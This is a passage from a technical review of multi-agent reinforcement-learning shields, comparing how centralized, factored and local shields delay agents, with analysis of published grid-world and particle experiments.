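A shield also cannot ensure that the agents make progress. Consider a corridor with cells 1 to 5 in a row and a passing bay next to cell 3. Blue is in cell 2 and wants to reach cell 5. Orange is in cell 3 and wants to reach cell 1. The best safe policy takes four steps:

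| Step | Blue | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
| 1 | Cell 3 | Bay |
| 2 | Cell 4 | Cell 3 |
| 3 | Cell 5 | Cell 2 |
| 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 1 |

If collisions didn't matter, both agents would arrive within three steps, so avoiding collisions adds one step. An exact centralized shield permits every move in the table.

Suppose both agents have learned to head straight for their targets. Blue proposes "right" and orange proposes "left", which would make them swap cells and collide. If the shield's only substitute is "stay", it has to hold both agents, because holding just one would let the other drive into it. The state doesn't change, so the agents make the same proposals, the shield holds them again, and they can stay there forever without breaking the safety rule.

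Changing as few agents' actions as possible does not solve the problem. The shield could resolve the conflict by changing only orange's action, sending it into the bay so that blue can advance. But it could also change only orange's action by sending it back to cell 4 while blue moves into cell 3, which is just as safe. If the shield then sent blue back to cell 2 and let orange follow into cell 3, the agents would be where they started and could repeat this cycle forever.

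Random exploration can break the stand-off. If orange picks one of five actions at random on 5% of its steps, it has a 1% chance of trying the bay at each step in this position. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that such exploration allows a shield to support goals of the form "the agent eventually arrives". If the agent is certain to try every permitted action eventually, the shield only has to keep it out of states from which it can't reach the target. This no longer works if the agents stop exploring after training.

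Another option is to set a deadline, since "both agents arrive within 20 steps" is a safety rule. A shield for this rule would let blue and orange stand still for 16 steps and then permit only moves that complete the passage in four. This requires a larger model, because the shield must track the remaining time as well as the positions. Without a deadline, the designer has to decide when the shield should intervene. Early intervention may be unnecessary, since the agents might have resolved the conflict themselves.

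Stand-offs can also arise without a shield. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the penalty for collisions, agents that learned independently stopped trying to reach their targets on two of the four maps. A shield makes such large penalties unnecessary, but it does not give the agents an incentive to use the passing bay.

### When the same agent always yields

In the earlier example of two robots whose five-step routes cross in one cell, holding either robot for one step is safe and changes one action. The shield needs a tie-break, and the simplest is a fixed order in which blue goes first. In each of 100 runs, blue then takes five steps and orange takes six. If the shield deducts one point per correction, orange loses 100 points in total and blue loses none. Once orange has learned to wait without correction, the corrections stop, but orange still takes six steps in every run.

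The last robot arrives after six steps whichever one waits, so the tie-break affects when each robot arrives but not the team's best result. This matters if the robots belong to different owners or learn from their own rewards. A fair coin toss would give each robot an average of 5.5 steps. This is compatible with the convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues, which allows random substitutes as long as their probabilities stay fixed over time. Strict alternation is also possible, but the shield then has to remember which robot yielded last, and the learner has to see this for the argument to apply.

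Bharadwaj and colleagues use minimum-cost shields to choose between safe corrections. Their case study is a warehouse where drones carry packages from shelves to a loading area. The safety rules forbid two drones from being in the same row or charging at the same time. The designer assigns a positive cost to every correction and zero cost when the shield changes nothing. One version of the cost function assigns 1 to any intervention, and another assigns 1 for each drone whose action the shield changes. The designer can also assign higher costs to interrupting certain drones, such as those low on battery.

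The shield adds up these costs from the moment it first intervenes until its output agrees with the drones' own choices again, and it minimizes the worst-case total. The result can differ from minimizing the number of changed drones at each step. Suppose the shield can resolve a conflict either by holding one drone for three steps or by redirecting two drones for one step. If each changed drone adds 1 to the cost per step, the first option totals 3 and the second totals 2, so the minimum-cost shield redirects two drones. A shield that minimized only the current step's cost would hold one drone instead.

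A shield that minimizes total cost may interrupt the same drone every time, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also define fair shields. Könighofer (2019), in *Shield Synthesis for AI*, summarizes the fairness requirement as not always interfering with the same agent. Fairness and cost both concern interventions rather than lost time. Holding a drone for one step has a cost of 1 whether it arrives one step late or misses its turn at the charging station and has to wait for the next. Unless the designer includes such delays in the costs, the lowest-cost correction may still cause a long wait.

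## Waiting at the borders between shields

An exact centralized shield adds no steps beyond those that safety requires, but the computation needed to build one grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore proposed factored shields, each of which covers only one region of the map. Agents stay just as safe, but they may have to wait where two regions meet.

### What smaller shields save

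Two agents can stand on a nine-by-nine map of 81 cells in 81² = 6,561 ways, and four agents in 81⁴, or about 43 million. A centralized shield for four agents has to cover all 43 million placements, with 625 joint actions in each.

The map can be divided into nine blocks of 3 × 3 cells, the block size that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used in their grid worlds. For one block's shield, an agent is either in one of the nine cells or outside the block, which gives ten possible positions. An agent can make the five ordinary moves or ask to join or leave the block, which gives seven actions. A shield for two agents at a time therefore covers only 10² = 100 placements and 7² = 49 joint actions, however many agents are elsewhere on the map. Because any agent can ask to join, the designer can compute all the shields in advance and never has to recompute them for a new group.

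The saving shrinks when agents gather. A shield for four agents at a time covers 10,000 placements and 2,401 joint actions. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that factored shields scale well only if very few agents ever interact. The designer also has to fix the maximum number of agents per region beforehand. The algorithm has no separate step for a full region, so a shield for two agents would presumably have to block a third from entering, giving agents another reason to wait.

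### One step under factored shields

In the corridor of six cells, let shield 1 cover cells 1 to 3 and shield 2 cover cells 4 to 6. Blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4. Blue chooses to stay and orange chooses to move left. The algorithm of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues handles this step in three phases:

1. **Factorization.** The algorithm looks up which shield covers each agent's cell. Blue isn't going anywhere, so only shield 1 receives its action. Orange's move would cross the border, so the algorithm turns it into two requests, sending "leave" to shield 2 and "join" to shield 1.
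2. **Shielding.** Each shield checks the actions and requests it has received, without any information about the other shield's decision. Shield 2 accepts "leave". Shield 1 has to deal with "stay" from blue and "join" from orange, which together would put both agents in cell 3. It replaces "join" with the default action, "stay".
3. **Coordination.** For every agent with two requests, the algorithm compares the two results and carries out the move only if both shields accepted. Shield 1 refused, so orange stays in cell 4.

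Orange also receives the penalty for a corrected action. A centralized shield would have held orange too, so the border has cost nothing here.

Crossing a border doesn't always cause a delay either. Suppose blue moves left from cell 3 into cell 2 while orange moves left into cell 3. Only shield 1 decides on blue's move, so once it accepts the move, cell 3 is certain to be free. Shield 1 can then let orange in during the same step.

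### Why a follower has to wait

A green agent is now added in cell 5 and wants to move into cell 4 just as orange leaves it. Blue stays in cell 3. If shield 2 assumed that orange would leave, it would let green move. But shield 1 would block orange's move, the coordination phase would keep orange in cell 4, and green would run into it. The algorithm does not run the shields again after the coordination phase, so no later check would prevent the collision.

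The designer avoids this by making shield 2's safety game account for the worst case, in which an agent that asks to leave is still in its cell after the step. Shield 2 then makes the green agent wait until the orange agent has left. The safety proof in the 2021 paper depends on this precaution. If no agent changes region, each shield has checked every move in its own region. If an agent changes region and both shields accept the move, it is safe on both sides of the border. If the new region's shield rejects the move, the agent stays where it was, which is safe for its neighbours only because the old region's shield has already accounted for that outcome.

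The precaution sometimes causes an unnecessary delay. Suppose blue is in cell 1 instead of cell 3. Shield 1 now accepts orange, so green could safely follow in the same step, and a centralized shield would allow it. But shield 2 receives the same two requests as before, orange's to leave and green's to enter orange's cell, so it has to hold green in both cases.

Xiao and colleagues use the same situation to illustrate coordination overhead. They describe the agents that a shield holds this way as "stuck in place", although a single follower is stuck for only one step if its leader gets through.

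### A convoy at the border

The delay grows when several agents queue. Suppose *m* agents stand in single file in one region, with the leader in the last cell before the border. All of them are heading straight across it, and the cells beyond are free. Under an exact centralized shield, the whole line advances at every step. Agent *i* starts *i* − 1 cells behind the leader, so it crosses at step *i*.

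Under factored shields, the leader also crosses at step 1, but the shield has to hold agent 2 because the leader might have been refused entry. The agents behind agent 2 then have to stand still as well. At step 2, the border cell is empty, so agent 2 moves into it and the agents behind it each advance by one cell. A single shield decides on all these moves, so none of them has to wait for another. At step 3, agent 2 crosses and the rest of the line waits again. The pattern repeats every two steps, so agent *i* crosses at step 2*i* − 1.

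| Agent | Crosses under a centralized shield | Crosses under factored shields | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 1 | Step 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Step 2 | Step 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Step 3 | Step 5 | 2 |
| 4 | Step 4 | Step 7 | 3 |

The last agent therefore crosses *m* − 1 steps late. If this is the only route, no policy that the shields permit can avoid the delay. An agent can enter the border cell only in the step after its predecessor has left, and it needs another step to cross, so crossings are at least two steps apart. The fastest safe policy gets everyone across in *S* = *m* steps, while the fastest policy that the shields permit needs *B* = 2*m* − 1. The whole loss comes from the shields being conservative, so more training can't remove it. The agents' delays add up to *m*(*m* − 1)/2 steps, which is 6 for four agents and 45 for ten.

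A convoy that keeps moving loses this time only once. After the first border, there is an empty cell between each agent and the next. When the leader crosses a second border, its follower is two cells behind and won't enter the cell the leader is leaving until the next step, so no shield has to hold the follower back. The delay returns if the agents bunch up again, for example at a doorway.

A border across a doorway where robots queue therefore causes more delay than one across a quiet stretch of floor. Larger regions also reduce delay, since a straight route crosses a border every five cells with 5 × 5 blocks and every three with 3 × 3 blocks. However, their shields take more work to compute. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew their borders by hand, using knowledge of each problem, and left automatic methods to future work.

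Some safe moves stay impossible however long the agents wait. Suppose four robots fill a 2 × 2 square with a border down the middle, and each asks to move one cell clockwise. No two robots would swap cells or end up in the same one, so a centralized shield would let all four move at once. Under factored shields, the robot at the top right is due to enter the cell that the robot at the bottom right is asking to leave. The right-hand shield has to hold the top robot in place, so it must also refuse the robot coming from the left. The left-hand shield does the same on its side. All four robots stay put however often they repeat their requests, so they have to break up the square and take a longer route.

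### Two agents on four maps

Adalat and colleagues describe the 2021 paper as the first work on multi-agent shielding. Its experiments give early evidence of how much factored shields delay agents, though most involve only two agents. The four grid maps come from *Learning of Coordination* (2009), in which Melo and Veloso studied agents that interact only occasionally. These maps should favour factored shields, because borders cause delays only when agents are close together.

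Each agent had its own start and target, and stayed at the target once it arrived. An agent earned 100 points for arriving and lost 1 point for each valid move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. In each of ten runs, the agents trained for 1,000 episodes while their exploration rate fell steadily, and were then tested for ten episodes with 5% exploration. Each cell below gives the mean number of steps, followed by the mean reward, over all 100 test episodes.

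| Map (optimal steps) | Independent Q-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, centralized | CQ-learning, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR (5) | 30.35; −10.20 | 8.66; 89.53 | 7.03; 93.85 | 7.31; 93.74 |
| Pentagon (10) | 46.58; −19.17 | 10.96; 88.96 | 12.08; 88.44 | 13.20; 84.88 |
| MIT (18) | 20.84; 77.33 | 42.93; 30.38 | 28.38; 73.94 | 29.96; 37.96 |
| SUNY (10) | 34.80; −160.18 | 13.97; 84.78 | 11.97; 88.44 | 14.02; 83.77 |

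Agents under either kind of shield never collided with each other. Without a shield, the reported collision counts were between 0.2 and 0.9 for CQ-learning and reached 72.6 for independent Q-learning on the SUNY map. These counts must be totals over ten test episodes, because 72.6 collisions in one episode would have reduced the reward by 2,178 points. At 7.26 collisions per episode, the expected reward is about 100 − 35 − 218 = −153, close to the reported −160. Unshielded CQ-learning therefore produced between two and nine collisions in 100 test episodes, depending on the map. In the separate test with higher collision penalties, collisions under CQ-learning dropped quickly even at a fairly low penalty, but no penalty guaranteed zero collisions.

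On every map, agents needed more steps under factored shields than under the centralized shield: 4% more on ISR, 9% on Pentagon, 6% on MIT and 17% on SUNY. Waiting at borders would add steps, but it may not account for the whole increase. A convoy of two agents loses only one step, and the increases on Pentagon, MIT and SUNY are larger than that. The agents may have met near a border more than once or learned longer routes under factored shields. A count of refused requests would help separate these explanations, but the published results don't include one.

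The differences could also be due to chance, which is hard to rule out because the test results have no error bars. If the average number of steps varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of σ√(2/10), or about 0.45σ. For the MIT difference of 1.58 steps to be at least twice its standard error, σ would have to be below about 1.8 steps. That would be a surprisingly small spread on a map where agents under both kinds of shield averaged more than ten steps above the optimum. The four maps together are stronger evidence, because factored shields were slower on all of them, but that would still happen one time in 16 if the two kinds of shield were equally good.

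With the centralized shield, CQ-learning agents took fewer steps than unshielded agents on three maps, by 1.63 on ISR, 14.55 on MIT and 2.00 on SUNY. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that unsafe actions can destabilize learning, so removing them leads to better policies. On Pentagon, however, the centralized shield added 1.12 steps. Safety alone is unlikely to have required the extra steps, because the unshielded agents averaged 10.96 steps there with only about two collisions in 100 episodes. Either the shielded agents failed to learn a fast route that the shield permitted, or the difference is due to chance.

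The MIT map is the hardest to interpret because the choice of learning algorithm mattered more there than the choice of shield. Independent Q-learning did best on this map, though it did far worse than CQ-learning on the others. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did not combine independent Q-learning with a shield, so the results don't show whether factored shields would have slowed it down.

The low reward under factored shields on MIT is also puzzling. Unshielded CQ-learning has a similar shortfall there. It earned 30.38 points, but subtracting its steps and few collisions should leave about 54. Penalties for corrected actions can't explain the shortfall because there was no shield, so the agents probably hit walls two or three times per episode. Agents under factored shields may have done the same, but that would not explain why agents with the same learning algorithm avoided the walls under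 a centralized shield. The paper does not explain the difference.

### Four agents in open space

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tested factored shields with four agents, which were particles in an open area. The agents learned with MADDPG, whose neural networks let it handle more agents than CQ-learning can. Agents earned more reward as they got closer to their targets and lost one point for each collision. The researchers rounded positions to the nearest 0.1, which turned the area into a fine grid, and each shield covered 5 × 5 positions. Training lasted 20,000 episodes, again with ten runs.

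The agents trained on two tasks, called "cross" and "antipodal". Without a shield, they collided an average of 207 times during training on cross, or about once every 97 episodes. On antipodal, they collided 14,419 times, or about 0.72 times per episode. With factored shields, they had no collisions on either task.

Rewards on the cross task were similar with and without shields. On the antipodal task, the unshielded agents received higher rewards. They had little reason to avoid one another, since 0.72 collisions per episode lowered their reward by only 0.72 points. As the task's name suggests, the agents were heading for opposite sides, so their direct routes would have brought them close together, and any safe team would have had to give up some reward to keep its agents apart.

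Part of the lost reward therefore comes from enforcing safety at all, and waiting at borders may account for another part. Separating the two would require a centralized shield for four agents as a baseline. The paper also reports these rewards only as learning curves, without step counts. Factored shields fell behind on the task with more close encounters, which could be due to delays at borders or to a large loss of reward from enforcing safety.

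### Whether shielding compromises learning

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues conclude that both kinds of shield guarantee safety "without compromising the learning performance", meaning the speed of convergence and the quality of the learned policies. The grid results mostly support the claim about quality if the comparison is with unshielded CQ-learning. Agents under factored shields needed fewer steps than unshielded agents on ISR and MIT, almost the same number on SUNY and 20% more on Pentagon. Their reward was higher on two maps and lower on the other two. On the antipodal task, the unshielded agents earned a higher reward, which is harder to reconcile with the claim, although the researchers point out that these agents also had many more collisions.

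The evidence on convergence speed is weaker. The learning curves level off both with and without shields, which shows that shielded agents still converge. But the paper doesn't report how many episodes this takes, so a moderate slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

Comparing shielded agents with unshielded ones also can't rule out coordination overhead, because any benefit from blocking unsafe actions can offset the steps lost at borders. The 2021 paper acknowledges that factored shields sometimes lead to less optimal policies than centralized ones, and suggests the delay when agents switch shields as one reason. ElSayed-Aly's 2024 dissertation, *Safe Sequential Decision Making in Uncertain Environments*, likewise says that factored shields scale better but the centralized shield is "closer to optimal".

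The later grid experiments by Xiao and colleagues are consistent with the border explanation. Agents needed fewer steps and reached higher maximum rewards with merging shields than with factored ones, and merging two shields removes the border between them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of borders, because merging shields, unlike factored ones, look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Xiao and colleagues also had no centralized shield to show how fast a safe team could have been. They could not use factored shields in their other test environment, an unbounded space where a designer cannot compute shields for every region in advance.

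## Safe joint actions that local shields cannot permit

Factored shields still have to compare decisions whenever an agent crosses a border. Local shields avoid this exchange because each one restricts a single agent without information about the others' choices. The agents can then act safely without communicating, but the shields block some safe joint actions, and this can happen anywhere on the map.

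### Every combination has to be safe

A local shield gives its agent a list of permitted actions. If one agent may wait or go forward and another may wait, turn left or turn right, the two can take any of 2 × 3 = 6 joint actions. All six have to be safe, since neither shield has information about the other agent's choice. A set of joint actions formed by letting each agent choose freely from its own list is called a product set. The safe joint actions in a state often don't form a product set, and local shields then have to exclude some of them.

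Adalat and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1 at the same moment. Suppose that 1 means entering a narrow crossing and 0 means waiting:

| | Agent 2 waits (0) | Agent 2 enters (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits (0)** | Safe | Safe |
| **Agent 1 enters (1)** | Safe, and best for the team | Collision |

A centralized shield permits the three safe joint actions (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The strictest kind of local shield permits an action only if it is safe whatever the teammate does. Under this rule neither agent may enter, because the other might enter too. Only (0,0) remains, so both agents have to wait and the team loses its best action. In three of the six benchmarks that Adalat and colleagues tested, no workable local shield meets this requirement.

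The strict test rules out some safe joint actions. If agent 1 may choose from {0, 1} and agent 2 from {0}, the lists allow (0,0) and (1,0). Swapping the lists allows (0,0) and (0,1). All three joint actions are safe, but no pair of lists can allow them all without also allowing the unsafe (1,1), because both lists would have to include 1. The designer can keep only two of the three and has to decide in advance which agent may enter.

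Designers usually make this decision without knowing the rewards, which the shield's model leaves out. If they give the choice to agent 1, the team keeps its best joint action, (1,0). If they give it to agent 2, the team loses that action, and the proof that minimal intervention preserves the best safe policy no longer applies.

When every agent sees the full state, some product set always preserves the best result. Adalat and colleagues note that a finite cooperative game of this kind has a deterministic optimal joint policy. Such a policy needs only one joint action in each state, and a single joint action is itself a product set. However, it is hard to find the right product set before the agents have learned anything about rewards.

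### The loss grows with the number of agents

Now suppose that *n* agents share the crossing and at most one may enter at a time. The *n* + 1 safe joint actions are "everyone waits" and, for each agent, "this agent enters and the others wait". At most one agent's list can include "enter", because two agents with that option might enter at once. That agent can enter or wait and the others can only wait, so the largest safe product set holds two joint actions. If all agents must have the same list, only "everyone waits" is left.

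| Agents | Safe joint actions | Largest product set | Same list for every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 2 | 1 |

Other rules are even less suited to local shields. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives the example of a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. If each of ten agents either picks the action or doesn't, 512 of the 1,024 joint actions are safe. But if any one agent changes its choice, the even number becomes odd and the joint action becomes unsafe. Local shields must therefore leave each agent only one option, so they can permit only one of the 512 safe joint actions.

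### Taking turns by a shared clock

Agents that share a clock can regain access to the crossing without exchanging messages. At step *t*, the shields let only agent 1 + (*t* mod *n*) enter. The shields still permit only a product set of two joint actions at each step, but over *n* steps they permit every safe joint action at least once.

The price is waiting. An agent that reaches the crossing at a random moment has to wait 0, 1, 2, … or *n* − 1 steps for its turn, each with equal probability. The mean wait is

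(0 + 1 + … + (*n* − 1)) / *n* = (*n* − 1)/2.

With two agents, this is half a step. With ten, it is 4.5 steps, and an unlucky agent waits nine.

Only part of this waiting is coordination overhead. If *k* of the *n* agents reach the crossing together and each needs one step to pass, a centralized shield can let them through one after another, so they wait (*k* − 1)/2 steps on average. The clock adds an average of (*n* − *k*)/2 steps to that, and this addition is the overhead. With ten agents in total, the average overhead per waiting agent is 4.5 steps when one arrives alone, three when four arrive together, and zero when all ten do. Rotation therefore wastes the most time when traffic is light, because most turns go to agents that are not at the crossing.

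The agents' clocks must also be synchronized. If one agent's clock runs a step behind, two agents are allowed to enter at the same time once every cycle.

### Splitting a centralized shield

Working out product sets by hand is impractical for a large shield. Melcer and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that splits a centralized shield into local ones. It is meant for cooperative agents that can't communicate but observe the same safety-relevant information, such as their relative positions.

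Besides keeping every combination of permitted actions safe, local shields often have to remember something about the past, and without communication, each agent's shield must update this memory on its own. Melcer and colleagues describe agents that each control a water valve and see how much water flows through every valve, but not whether the others' valves are open. Water doesn't always flow through an open valve, so an agent that sees no flow through another agent's valve for one step can't tell whether that valve is open. A rule about how long valves must stay open treats the two cases differently, and the agents' shields could then disagree about what is safe next.

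For every state of the centralized shield and every observation that can occur in it, the algorithm builds the lists as follows:

1. Pick any safe joint action, and start each agent's list with that agent's part of it.
2. Take an action that is not yet on some agent's list, and combine it with everything on the other agents' current lists.
3. Add the action if all these combinations are safe and if the next observation will still tell every agent which state the shield has moved to. Otherwise, reject it.
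4. Continue until every action of every agent has had its turn.

At the two-agent crossing, the algorithm might start from (0,0). It tries "enter" for agent 1 and adds it because (1,0) is safe. It then tries "enter" for agent 2, which would allow (0,1) and (1,1), and rejects it because (1,1) is a collision. Agent 1 now has what Melcer and colleagues call the "right of way". If the algorithm had started from (0,1), agent 2 would have had the right of way, whichever agent came first in the order.

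Each list starts with one action, so none is empty. If the centralized shield's permitted actions already form product sets and its next state is always identifiable, the split keeps every joint action that shield permits. Otherwise, the result depends on the starting action and order, which the algorithm chooses arbitrarily, without considering reward. At a crossing where the shield's state stays the same while an agent waits, the agent without the right of way could wait forever. This is less likely on an open grid, since the agents' relative positions change as they move and a different agent may have priority in the next position.

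### Two agents under split shields

Melcer and colleagues tested the split on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used. Two agents had to swap places or, in a second version, reach the same targets from random starting positions. The rewards largely matched those of the 2021 tests, except that the agents received their 100 points only after both had arrived. Each agent learned independently with Q-learning for 2.5 million steps, in ten runs per setting.

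Of the 25 joint actions, the centralized shield permitted an average of 23.30 across its states, and the local shields permitted 22.07, or 5% fewer. The difference is larger relative to the number of blocked actions, which rises from an average of 1.70 to 2.93, or by 72%.

The table shows mean returns with standard errors. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Starts | Map | Centralized shield | Local shields | Difference |
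|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ISR | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fixed | MIT | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Fixed | Pentagon | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | −7.0 |
| Fixed | SUNY | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | +3.3 |
| Random | ISR | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | −2.5 |
| Random | MIT | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | +0.6 |
| Random | Pentagon | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | −8.1 |
| Random | SUNY | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | −5.0 |

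No shielded team had a collision in testing, while unshielded teams had up to 12.3 per 100 episodes. Melcer and colleagues correctly conclude that neither kind of shield is consistently better. Four of the eight differences between the shields exceed two standard errors, although the paper describes the differences as generally within the margin of error. Of those four, two favour the local shields, by 0.6 and 3.3 points, and two favour the centralized shield, by 5.0 and 8.1 points. Averaged over all eight settings, teams with local shields scored about 2.5 points lower than teams with the centralized shield.

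Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) repeated the grid tests in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, with 50 runs, no random moves during testing, and discounted returns, which put the scores on a different scale. On Pentagon with random starts, the centralized shield again scored higher, at 39.6 ± 2.8 against 32.4 ± 1.9 for the 2022 split. On SUNY with random starts, the gap disappeared. The loss on Pentagon is therefore the best-supported sign of overhead in these experiments.

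The shields' restrictions alone don't seem to explain even that loss. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers also tested each trained team under the other kind of shield. Teams trained under the centralized shield lost at most 1.2 points when local shields replaced it, and only 0.6 on Pentagon with random starts. The local shields thus permitted nearly everything these teams had learned to do. Teams trained under local shields on Pentagon had learned worse policies, and they scored only about three points more under the centralized shield.

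### Why the local shields did so well

The split shields were tested under easy conditions. With two agents, a product set can keep two of the three safe joint actions at a crossing, but with ten it can keep only two of eleven. The agents also had room to move. When they are far apart, all 25 joint actions are safe and form a product set, so splitting the shield removes no safe actions. When they are close, Melcer and colleagues explain, the local shields let at most one agent move into a contested area. The other can usually wait for a step or go around.

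The centralized baseline may also have been weak. Melcer and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that a centralized shield can make an agent's situation seem less predictable. It may permit an action at one moment and block it the next because of something the agent can't see, such as its teammate's choice. A local shield always permits the same actions for the same observation. The unpredictability under the centralized shield might then hurt the team's learning more than the extra freedom helps.

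The 2022 paper's other task fits this explanation. Two particles with momentum had to change their relative position without colliding or drifting more than ten units apart. Local shields permitted 20.81 joint actions on average, against 21.67 for the centralized shield. When the agents observed both positions and velocities, the two kinds of shield gave identical mean returns, 91.6 with fixed starts and 94.6 with random ones. When the agents observed only positions, the local shields did better:

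| Starts | Centralized shield | Local shields | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 70.9 ± 5.8 | 82.8 ± 2.3 | 67.8 ± 3.0 |
| Random | 70.8 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 1.4 | 33.2 ± 2.4 |

The centralized shield allowed every joint action that the local shields allowed, so a team that never needed correction under local shields would have earned the same under the centralized one. The local shields' ten-point advantage therefore probably comes from easier learning. However, the 2024 paper repeated the random-start test with 50 runs and found no such advantage. The 2022 split scored 26.0 ± 3.2, and the centralized shield scored 29.7 ± 3.8. The effect may depend on details of the training.

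The split may therefore have removed useful joint actions even though returns were comparable, because easier learning can offset part of the loss. These experiments also had only two agents, so they can't show how much a split reduces returns when many agents compete for one crossing.

### Allowing for every state an agent cannot rule out

The 2022 algorithm needs all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. Robots in different rooms don't. Melcer and colleagues removed this requirement in 2024 by giving each agent a list for each of its own observations. Since several states can look the same to an agent, the list may include only actions that are permitted in all of them:

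list of agent *i* for observation *o* = intersection of agent *i*'s lists over every state that could produce *o*.

Suppose an agent in a corner can't see whether another agent is nearby, so it may take only actions that are permitted in both possible states. If one state permits "right" and "down" and the other permits only "right", the agent has to go right. If the two states have no permitted action in common, it is left with none.

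The way the designer splits each state's safe joint actions between the agents determines whether the lists of permitted actions overlap. Melcer and colleagues describe two agents with two actions each, who must choose the same action in one state and different actions in another. Agent 1 can tell the states apart, but agent 2 can't. If the shields fix agent 1's action, agent 2 needs a different action in each state, so its list is empty. To keep the team safe, the shields have to fix the action of agent 2, which has less information, and let agent 1 adapt to the state.

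The number of combinations of splits grows exponentially with the number of states, so trying them all would take too long. For each state, the 2024 algorithm first finds every split to which no further action can be added. The two-agent crossing has two such splits, one giving each agent the right of way. The algorithm then chooses among the splits using a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The conditions require that each state has a chosen split, that no list contains an action excluded by a split it depends on, and that at least one action remains available for every observation. The general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. This one always stops, but it sometimes reports failure when suitable shields exist.

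A limited view does not always rule out safe actions. In one set of tests, agents on the grid maps could see each other only within two cells. Agents farther apart can't collide in the next step, so every state they might confuse permits all actions, and intersecting the sets of permitted actions removes none.

The same paper's "Flashlight" task is much harder. Two agents on an open grid must move at every step and can see only adjacent cells, so both might enter the cell between them without seeing each other first. Either agent can switch on a flashlight, which lets them see each other within five cells for one step and then must recharge. Only the SAT method could find local shields for this task. Melcer and colleagues also let the shields use earlier observations, because an agent that saw its teammate a moment ago can rule out many of the teammate's possible positions. The table gives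 the mean discounted returns on a 6 × 6 grid with random starts.

| Recharge time | Local, current observation only | Local, one earlier observation | Local, two earlier observations | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 |

As the recharge time grows, the agents spend more steps without knowing where the other is, and the local shields have to forbid more. With a recharge time of six and no memory, the agents scored about 100 points below those under the centralized shield. A memory of two earlier observations cut the gap to 14 points. Some of this remaining gap comes from the agents' limited view rather than from the restriction to product sets, since the centralized shield also has access to positions that the agents can't see. No shield confined to the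 agents' view could avoid that part of the gap.

More memory makes the shields harder to compute. Adding two earlier observations on the 6 × 6 grid increased the number of true-or-false variables from about 15,000 to nearly 26 million. On a 10 × 10 grid, the researchers used at most one earlier observation, and the results varied widely. With a recharge time of two and random starts, local shields scored 57.2 ± 2.4 and the centralized shield scored 16.9 ± 14.3. With a recharge time of four, local shields scored −55.1 and the centralized shield scored 38.9.

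### Local shields that keep agents in place

The Flashlight results come from varying the information available to the shields. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (April 2026) instead compares two shields that have the same information and enforce the same rule. In these decision processes, each agent sees only part of the state and acts on its own.

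In this method, the designer writes a short program that describes which states the team may enter next. A compiler turns the program into a global shield and chooses the largest product set it can find among the safe joint actions. It then derives a local shield for each agent. The local shield tracks all situations consistent with what its agent has observed and permits only actions that are acceptable in every one. If no action qualifies, the shield fails.

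The program is needed in an example with two blind agents. Each agent's observation never changes, and no action is safe on its own, so a shield based only on the current observation can't work. The researchers wrote a program that takes the team through three prescribed positions, after which both agents are at their targets. The local shields need only a count of the steps taken, similar to the shared clock at the crossing. A model checker, which examines every possible run, found no chance of a collision or a shield failure.

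The main comparison used small random grids and two programs. P1 requires only that the next state always be safe. Because it has a single branch, the permitted joint actions must be safe in every state the shield treats as possible, which often forces agents to stay where they are. P2 has a separate branch for each combination of observations, so the shield can permit different actions in different situations. The safety rule forbade two agents from occupying the same cell but allowed them to swap cells.

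The first test used agents that picked at random from their permitted actions. The table shows how often all agents reached their targets. The view radius is how far an agent can see, in cells.

| Grid and agents | View radius | No shield | P1 | P2 | Shield failures under P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, two agents | 2 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 4 × 4, two agents | 1 | 27.3% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
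| 4 × 4, two agents | 0 | 27.3% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 4 × 4, three agents | 2 | 3.1% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 4 × 4, three agents | 1 | 3.1% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| 3 × 3, three agents | 1 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 29.2% | 36.3% |

No agents collided under either shield, P1 or P2, while unshielded agents collided in 73% to 99% of runs. With two agents and a view radius of two, 5.1% of teams finished under P1 and 92.9% under P2. The need to avoid collisions can't explain this difference, because P2 prevented them too.

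The researchers then trained two agents with Q-learning on 3 × 3 grids with a view radius of one. Agents trained under P1 reached the targets only slightly more often than random agents under P1. Agents trained under P2 were among the best and never collided. The researchers report these results only as curves, so the sizes of the gaps are approximate.

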